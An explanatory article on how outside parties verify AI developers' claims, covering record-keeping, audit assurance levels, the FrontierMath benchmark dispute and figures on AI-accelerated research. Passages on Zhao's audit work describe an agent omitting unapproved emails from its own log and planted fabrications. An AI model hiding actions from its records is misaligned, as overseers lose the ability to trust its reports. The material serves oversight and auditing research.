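# How outside parties verify AI development through information access and records

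## What it takes to check a claim about an AI project

Companies that build advanced AI systems make many claims about their own work, such as that a model cannot help an amateur build a weapon, that AI has sped up their research by some amount, or that staff followed a safety procedure. Most of the evidence for these claims is inside the company. Outside verification means testing the claims from outside the project. The outside parties who do this testing, or rely on it, include anyone who does not run the project but has reason to check it, such as an independent director, an investor, an evaluator, a regulator or a court. What they can establish depends on whether somebody made a record at the time, who has held it since, and whether any law or contract lets an outsider see it.

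The problem is worst at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level. Their staff often use a new model in their own work before the public has heard of it. Outsiders see very little of this use, which is called internal deployment.

### One claim and what it leaves out

One example is the claim "this model was tested before staff used it". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar claim in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic described a new 24-hour testing window in which a team ran roughly a dozen quick assessments while the company kept the model out of agentic tools, which let a model act for itself, for instance by writing and running code. Research leadership reviewed the findings before lifting the block. With earlier models, staff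 could start work as soon as evaluations made during training suggested that a version was ready.

The short form of the claim is still hard to check because it is unclear what would make it false. The testers were staff, so staff literally used the model before the testing ended. "The model" was one early version, and Anthropic adjusted the training several times. "Tested" is also vague, since it could mean a dozen quick checks or a company's full set of evaluations before release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", apparently more powerful than Mythos, which it had no plan to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That model had not been through the full suite of evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

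Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if it specifies, before anyone reaches a verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. The outsider must also be able to obtain the records. Zhao had in mind AI agents that do things like send emails, but the standard also works for claims about AI projects. A checkable version of the testing claim might be that nobody outside a named test group ran this version in an agentic tool until leadership signed off. The records would be the access log of those tools, the dated test results and the written sign-off. One session by somebody outside the group before the sign-off would contradict the claim. A complete log with no such session, together with the results and the sign-off, would support it.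 If part of the log is missing and the rest shows no such session, the checker should answer "undecidable" and name the missing record.

### From the event to a published finding

Before an outsider can publish a finding about a test, the test must leave a record, and somebody must keep that record unaltered. The outsider must then get to see the record, understand it, and be free to report what it shows.

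Recording can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web recounted an example from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of the company's periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic could review the exchanges later only because the raw transcripts (the stored records of what a model was told and wrote) survived. It used another model to check every human turn and found 1,197 high-risk transcripts. All but 62 came from its own teams or from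 red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The testing claim has the same weakness. If the internal tools do not log who opened a session and when, no later inspection can show that nobody opened one early. Proof that the settings included a block is not enough because, as Zhao points out, a configuration shows only what a system could do, and establishing what it did requires a record of the run.

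Keeping a complete record is hard. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders, under a policy that a person must approve each email in advance. The firm lost an hour of the approval log in a storage migration, and the surviving record shows no approval for one email. The right verdict for that email is "undecidable" rather than "violation", because someone may have approved it during the missing hour. In another example, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, meaning each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before. The log passes every check, but it lists three emails while the mail gateway counted four.

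A signature cannot reveal that an agent left an action out of its log. An agent that sends two approved emails in a month can produce the same log as one that also sends a third, unapproved email and omits it. Any rule based only on the log must therefore give both cases the same verdict. "Contradicted" would be wrong for the first case, and "supported" would be wrong for the second. Telling them apart requires a second record that the audited party does not write. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain on the log that an agent's software kept about itself caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. A single authenticated exception can contradict a claim, but supporting a claim requires a record that would have shown any exception.

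The access log for the testing claim should come from people with no stake in early access. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains its published rules for testing its models and judging when a risk is too high. It also includes a plan for the stage at which AI could automate research. The company would keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search them for problems. This would greatly improve recording, but outside sceptics would still be relying on logs that the company keeps about itself.

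Checking a claim also requires the right to see the relevant information. In August 2026 a group led by US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that the company's reply had not fully answered. One was which period, models and kinds of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered. Without that information, an outside party can't tell whether those were nearly all the relevant runs or a convenient selection.

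Even if an outsider sees all the records and confirms that testing came before staff use, a pass does not establish that the model was safe to use. Anthropic acknowledged that the 24-hour window missed the most concerning behaviours it eventually observed in Mythos Preview, which emerged only when staff were using the model under monitoring. Its automated auditor had trouble imitating very long working sessions, many of the worst behaviours were too rare to show up in a small sample, and the deadline led testers to focus on blatant failures. The company still thought the exercise worth repeating.

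Finally, the outsider has to be free to publish. Some contracts give the company editorial control over what an evaluator publishes, so readers cannot tell whether the evaluator found no problems or the company suppressed them. An evaluator may also soften its findings if its next contract depends on the company's goodwill.

### Disclosure, attestation and verification

A company chooses what to say in its disclosures, which include system cards and Risk Reports. Some are very candid, but a company can only disclose what it has noticed. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in its February 2026 Risk Report, which it published while the contractor filters were still off. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had not considered the affected platforms. In August, Anthropic revised the February rating to "low".

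Attestation goes further because the company or a named officer formally vouches that something is true and is accountable if it is not. The Office of Rep. Casar sought something similar when it asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had reported were the only ones. An affirmation adds no evidence of its own, but it makes the consequences of being wrong more serious, which gives somebody a reason to check before signing.

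Verifying a claim means that someone other than its maker tests it against evidence. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR and an internal review team had evidence that the published text left out. Both agreed with the report's overall assessment of the risk but doubted parts of its argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but it recommended that the company's surveys of how staff use its models have a bigger sample and finer-grained answers.

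For the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it look for omissions in the draft. According to The Next Web, the resulting review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete removal of one incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Few outside evaluators get such access, but the reviewer was the company's own product, working on the company's terms, so this is better counted as unusually frank disclosure than as outside verification.

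### Who can demand what

An information right is an entitlement, by law or contract, to receive or inspect certain information. Outside parties hold very different information rights.

| Outside party | Source of the right | What it can ordinarily demand | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent director | Company law | Company records and answers from managers, as the role requires | Must know what to ask for |
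| Investor | Contract; securities law for public companies | Financial reports and agreed updates | Seldom reaches technical records |
| Evaluator | Contract with the developer | The model access and documents that the contract lists | The developer can refuse or not renew |
| Regulator | Statute | Reports, documents and answers within its powers | Only the subjects the statute covers |
| Court | Rules of procedure | Documents and testimony, under penalty | Only the dispute before it, often years later |

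A letter from an individual legislator, like Casar's, does not by itself compel the recipient to do anything. Some rights to check a company's claims also go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can now demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, but it had not asked for one when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

### Capability, pace and process

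Claims about AI projects also differ in the evidence that could settle them. Some concern what a model can do, others how fast research is moving, and others whether staff followed a safety process. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes claims of the first two kinds. Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the speed of internal research was in line with current trends.

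Claims about a model's capabilities are the easiest to check, because an outsider with access to the model can rerun the test. The score must still be interpreted carefully. Zhao gives the example of a tool that looks for AI agents with more permissions than their task needs. It scores 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score ranges from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the test data came from, and a rule that flags everything scores 0.601.

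No comparable test exists for the pace of research. A claim about pace depends on company-wide figures, staff surveys and some estimate of how the work would have gone without AI, and an outsider has none of these unless the company shares them.

A process claim, such as the one about testing before use, concerns a past event that nobody can rerun, so checking it depends entirely on records from the time. Unrecorded channels, such as conversations and self-deleting messages, therefore hinder checks of this kind of claim the most.

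### Why companies limit access

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Training methods are trade secrets, and rival developers may share the same few evaluators. Each additional person with deep access creates another way someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier developers. Some information is also dangerous to release. An exact account of how a safeguard failed, for example, would help the next attacker. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for redaction (removing information before others see a document). Privacy is another reason, because transcripts contain whatever users typed and the law limits who may read them.

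In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes a tradeoff between transparency and security and suggests practical ways to soften it, such as having auditors work on site or on company laptops. Others have tried secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that protect both sides' material, but by the start of 2026 only on small systems that were not in real use. These methods don't fully solve the problem with redaction, which is that nobody can tell whether a cut was necessary or just convenient without reading the missing text. Anthropic partly addresses this by showing the full version to internal reviewers and some external ones and asking them whether the cuts were appropriate, but the public then has to trust the reviewers.

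### Four levels of assurance

The access an outsider needs depends on how much confidence they need in the claim. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit think tank that Miles Brundage co-founded to promote outside audits of frontier developers. It launched in January 2026 with a paper by Brundage and coauthors at dozens of organisations. The paper grades audits from assurance level 1 to 4, based on how much confidence each level can support.

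| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering); a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Catches glaring problems, but takes most company statements at face value |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the system's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | Rests mainly on direct evidence; catches negligence and cherry-picked results, but assumes no active deception |
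| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Catches most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Holds even if the company is actively trying to deceive |

The group recommends level 1 now as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts METR's 2025 review of the sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. It considers level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. It estimates that a level 1 audit would cost \$300,000–\$600,000, a level 2 audit about \$1 million or more, and higher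 levels several million a year, though it calls these figures very uncertain. The group wants such audits to happen, so its estimates may be optimistic.

A level 1 audit could not verify that a model was tested before staff used it, because the auditor would mostly be reading the company's own description. A level 2 audit could verify this if the company's records were accurate. One of the paper's sample findings at that level is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Someone who suspected the company of hiding a session in which staff used the model before testing would want a level 3 audit, and a rival government would probably require at least level 4.

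## The FrontierMath benchmark and a spoken promise not to train on it

An outsider learns little from rerunning a capability test if the developer has already used the answers to improve the model. OpenAI held most of the answers to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it announced a record score on them. It had made a spoken promise not to train on the problems, and neither OpenAI nor the benchmark's creators have described any other restriction on training.

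### A benchmark with an undisclosed owner

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which Epoch kept unpublished so that models could not learn the answers online. Existing models solved no more than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had scored 25.2%. That day Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

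In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained publicly that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and said the two organisations had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training" (Meyer 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*).

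Epoch then described the contract in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor, which it requested before the November launch but received only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, and Epoch accepted that it should have told them systematically. The account covers ownership, access and publication, but it does not mention the agreement about training.

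OpenAI owned FrontierMath, had most of the solutions and had graded its own model, but for a month most people took the 25% as a score on an independent benchmark. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed the score was accurate but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test.

### What the promise left open

A spoken promise, even a sincere or legally binding one, gives outside parties no text to check conduct against. The public has only Besiroglu's one-sentence paraphrase of this promise, which does not make clear whether "these materials" included rewritten versions of the problems or new problems modelled on them. Meyer reported that the critic Gary Marcus asked OpenAI about this sort of indirect use. It is also unclear whether the promise covered the harder problems that OpenAI commissioned later.

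It is also unclear who was bound by the promise, because nobody has said publicly who at OpenAI made it or whether the people who assemble its training data heard about it. A company can break an agreement like this by accident if one team makes the promise and another collects the data without knowing about it. The uncertainty is more serious because of OpenAI's ownership, since an owner can normally use its property as it likes unless it has agreed otherwise. If a dispute had reached a court, Epoch would have had to prove what the two sides said. Outsiders face much the same difficulty with the review of OpenAI's leadership that ended without a written report.

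The promise's biggest weakness is probably that it covers only training, because a developer can get a lot out of a benchmark without training on it. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a separate model that grades each step of another model's reasoning. Developers can use such a grader to steer training, and hard problems with known answers are a good way to check that the grader works. One commenter argued that machine learning research consists largely of trying things and seeing what helps, so a lab that can run a good test whenever it likes will improve faster.

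Choosing between model versions can also inflate a score, even if a company keeps a promise not to train on the problems. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 25% of problems like these in the long run. It tests them all on the same 250 problems and announces the best result. Luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will typically be about 30%. Versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so the real effect would be smaller.

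Some commenters thought the worry was overdone. OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems at little cost for a company of its size, so access to FrontierMath may have saved it only a little time. That is a fair reply to the concern that Epoch had helped OpenAI build better models, but it does not address whether the score could be trusted. A company that tunes its models on its own private test would not present the result as a record on another organization's benchmark.

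OpenAI's denial went further than the promise. Nat McAleese, a researcher at the company, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". If true, OpenAI did not use the data to train these models or to choose between versions of them. The claim is fairly plausible because o3 appeared only about six weeks after the benchmark. But the denial covered only those two models, not later ones. It was also one employee's post, which is a weaker assurance than an attestation by a company officer.

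OpenAI held all the records that could show a breach, including lists of what went into the training data and logs of every time someone ran a model on the problems. Epoch's account of the contract mentions no right to inspect them. Getting the promise in writing, as several people urged at the time, would have fixed the terms and given OpenAI more to lose by breaking them, but it would not have let anyone detect a breach.

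### What 50 held-out problems can detect

Epoch's remedy was a held-out set of problems whose answers the developer never receives. If a model does much better on the exposed problems than on held-out ones of equal difficulty, its developer probably used the answers. Epoch can make this comparison without seeing the company's records or trusting its word.

In January 2025 Epoch was still finalising the set, which was to contain 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this an illusion because, if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same. He is right that the arrangement does not rule out deliberate cheating, but it does make cheating more expensive, and someone would have to set out to do it. Withholding the solutions also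 works well against a more ordinary risk, that somebody copies an answer key into the training data by mistake.

The set's small size is a more serious weakness. If a model's true success rate is $p$, its score on $n$ problems has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.25$ and $n = 50$, this is 6.1 percentage points, so 95% of scores will fall between roughly 13% and 37%. A held-out score of either 15% or 35% would therefore be compatible with OpenAI's announcement.

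Comparing the two groups of problems adds the uncertainty of the exposed score. With 250 exposed problems and 50 held out, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50}} \approx 0.067$$

and a gap has to reach about 13 points to stand out at the usual 95% level. Even a true gap of that size would show up only about half the time. To catch one four times in five, it would need to be about 19 points. The five-point boost from picking the best of 20 versions would escape notice nearly nine times in ten.

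The actual sets differ slightly from the plan. Epoch published 10 of the 300 problems as samples, which left 290. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 and the solutions to 237, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, so the held-out set contains 53. Epoch calls the original problems Tiers 1–3. It later added a harder Tier 4, which had 48 private problems in its first version. The figures below assume a true score of 25%.

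| Set | Exposed | Held out | Does OpenAI have the held-out statements? | 95% range of held-out score | Gap that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 plan | 250 | 50 | Yes | 13%–37% | 13 points |
| Tiers 1–3, first version | 237 | 53 | Yes | 13%–37% | 13 points |
| Tier 4, first version | 28 | 20 | No | 6%–44% | 25 points |

Tier 4 meets Romer's objection, because Epoch withholds both the statements and the solutions of the held-out problems. But with only 20 such problems, the comparison can reveal only a very large effect. The secrecy is also imperfect, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. Epoch ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through a different host for data security, but it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website.

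Epoch AI has since published the comparison for several OpenAI models, and none of the results points clearly to misuse. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 exposed problems in Tier 4 and 10 of the 20 held-out ones, the reverse of what leaked answers would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro also did worse on the exposed Tier 4 problems, solving 25% of them and 55% of the held-out ones. On Tiers 1–3 it solved 52% of the exposed problems and 42% of the held-out ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction leaked answers would produce, but at scores near 50% it would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. These results make large-scale memorisation of the answers unlikely for those two models, though they can't exclude a modest advantage. Both models also came out about a year or more after o3.

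### Epoch's test of the released o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on April 18 Epoch published its own result for the model, a score of about 10%. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said the announced score of over 25% came from "aggressive" settings for test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25%, o teste independente diz “tente 10”* (2025) noted that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, which roughly matched Epoch's.

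Chance does not explain a 15-point difference on sets this large. Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs, but in its notes on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* it gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts) or allowed more test-time compute. The results may also differ because OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch used the later set of 290.

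The model had also changed between December and its release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning test, had tried the December version and found the released one significantly weaker. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

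Any of these could account for the difference, and an outsider could not tell how much each contributed. Glazer wrote that Epoch did not know what the higher scores for o3 and the smaller o3-mini meant, and that they might reflect extreme compute, tools or a majority vote over many attempts. He was fairly sure that no member of the public could get that performance from o3-mini, which scored 11% on Epoch's own test. To settle the matter, an outsider would have needed the December model itself, or at least a record of its settings and the number of attempts it made at each problem.

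The retest was even less informative about whether OpenAI had kept its spoken promise. OpenAI held the solutions to most of the 290 problems, so any benefit from having seen them would have raised Epoch's score as well as OpenAI's. Comparing results on exposed and held-out problems would have been more useful, but a commenter on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that the held-out results did not seem to be public. Still, the low score on the retest is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour, because a model that had memorised 237 of the answers should have scored far above 10%, whatever its compute budget.

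### Who runs FrontierMath in 2026

Epoch still maintains the benchmark and tests models from many companies on it, using a published scaffold and a fixed limit on how much text each model can process. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems, and Epoch now discloses this on the benchmark's page. Epoch has also become more open about its other paid work. It states that xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 without a non-disclosure agreement, and that Epoch would publish the results however the model performed. Google commissioned Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which includes a note that Epoch kept editorial control.

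The answer key also contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version after an AI-assisted review, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems affected at 42%. This casts some doubt on every earlier score, including both of o3's. The errors also make possible a check that needs no held-out set, since a model that repeatedly gave the key's wrong answers would be suspected of having trained on them. That would not be conclusive, because a model can make the same natural mistake as the problem's author.

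By then, top scores on the benchmark were close to the maximum. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in Epoch's own test, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic has no privileged access to the problems, so a model can now do well on them without the answer key, but this does not show how o3 got its score in 2024.

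OpenAI also continues to run the test itself. In September, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. The published scores for other models changed that day. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that one score for Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. These appear to be Tier 4 scores, since the first matches OpenAI's table and all three correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41. A reader who saw only the final page would not know the score had changed.

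Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark has no answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model gets a budget of \$300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four models scored zero. A sponsor with early access to these problems could still have its researchers work on them, but there would be no solutions that it had to promise not to use.

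## Company figures on how far AI has sped up AI research

Epoch could rerun FrontierMath itself, but claims about the pace of research depend on data that only the company has. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. In October, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Some proposed laws would depend on measures like these, so it matters whether outsiders could reproduce them.

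| Figure | What the company counted | Internal records | Who or what graded it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of the work | Share of research work at the "leads" level of a six-level scale | Slack messages and other work documents | Anthropic's own models | The documents, the list of tasks and the weight of each, the model's instructions and its ratings |
| Claude wrote over 90% of the code | Share of code contributions credited to Claude | Presumably the history of the code repositories | Presumably software applying a rule for crediting Claude | The repository history and the rule |
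| Agents completed 46% of tasks | Share of delegated tasks that agents finished unaided | Logs of agent sessions | An AI classifier | All the logs, including excluded sessions, and the classifier's verdicts and time estimates |

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's measure uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In February, under 1% of the work was at AL4. By August, over 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

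Raters must use judgement to tell close direction from supervision, and the written record may not contain the information they need. Suppose an engineer gives Claude a short request and then corrects it four times during the afternoon. If Slack holds only the request and the finished result, the task will look like AL4 when it was AL3. The total also depends on how the company divides work into tasks and how much each task counts. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so a method that gave weight to the number of tasks could produce a much higher share than one based on staff hours.

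Anthropic acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An outside evaluator could test for this risk by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks, without seeing the model's ratings, and publishing how often the two sets of ratings agreed. Anthropic plans to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company, to monitor these measures.

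### Counting code

The code figure should be the easiest of the three to reproduce. Software companies keep a history of every change to their code, so someone with access to that history could recalculate the figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May, so the September figure continues a trend.

Anyone recounting the code would still need to know the rule for crediting Claude. If Claude drafts 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 20 of them, one rule would credit Claude with 80 lines and another with all 100. The count may also include code that staff throw away a week later.

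Even an exact count is weak evidence of who is doing the research. OpenAI's pretraining researchers said that people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and that the company's models helped implement them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Commenters on a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa discussed why a large increase in code may not produce an equal increase in useful results. One wrote that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

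### The tasks behind OpenAI's 46%

OpenAI described its method in the first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026). An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November report used an updated version of this method.

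The overall success rate depends heavily on which tasks researchers delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% even if the agents did not improve at either. OpenAI cautioned that changes in delegation may explain part of its reported gain. Such changes can also lower the success rate, since researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

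The best way to separate the two would be to give the March and October models the same tasks. An outsider could do this only if OpenAI had kept the old model, the tasks and a snapshot of the code the agents were working on. The session logs alone would be enough to check the classifier, but not to run this comparison.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, because a lot of research has no clear outcome for weeks or months. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an outside test of such open-ended work, in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and they responded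 to criticism mainly by adding caveats. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But a classifier looking for a definite result would tend to miss tasks like these.

### From a share of work to a speed

None of the three figures measures how fast research is going. Suppose that the 26% of work Claude led took no time at all, and that everything else took as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 74, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. More generally, if AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

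$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.26$ and $s = 5$, this comes to 1.26.

The calculation treats the 26% as a share of the time the work would have taken without AI and assumes that the other 74% did not speed up. The second assumption is clearly wrong for Anthropic, since Claude also collaborated on at least another 64% of the work. If that part took half as long as before and the Claude-led part took no time, the 100-day project would take 42 days, and research would go about 2.4 times as fast. But the 26% figure is also compatible with no speed-up at all, which would be the result if supervising and correcting Claude took as long as doing the work by hand.

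AI progress may not speed up as much as staff do, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but noted that its available computing power had also grown. Estimates of how much staff productivity must rise to double overall progress differ widely. Anthropic estimated about 40-fold, ten times the roughly fourfold gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess of about fivefold. Because the two figures differ by a factor of eight, even a perfect measurement of staff productivity would not show how much faster the models are improving.

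### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, having already received private information about the pace of progress in a pilot with four AI companies. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

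METR's estimate depended on unpublished records. It was higher than the speed-up of 1.7 given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included training data on computing power and efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 staff interviews. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

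In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for one person doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company. In May, METR had already criticized the survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

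The access also let METR check one of Anthropic's published statements, which nobody could have done from public documents alone. In its August Risk Report, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

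Readers cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

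The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the rise to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

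OpenAI's own index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* compared this with the 14 points a year Epoch has measured since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two indexes use different benchmarks, but it shows no sign of a doubling at OpenAI.

### Tests that METR runs itself

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, doesn't require company records. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks took people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newest tasks.

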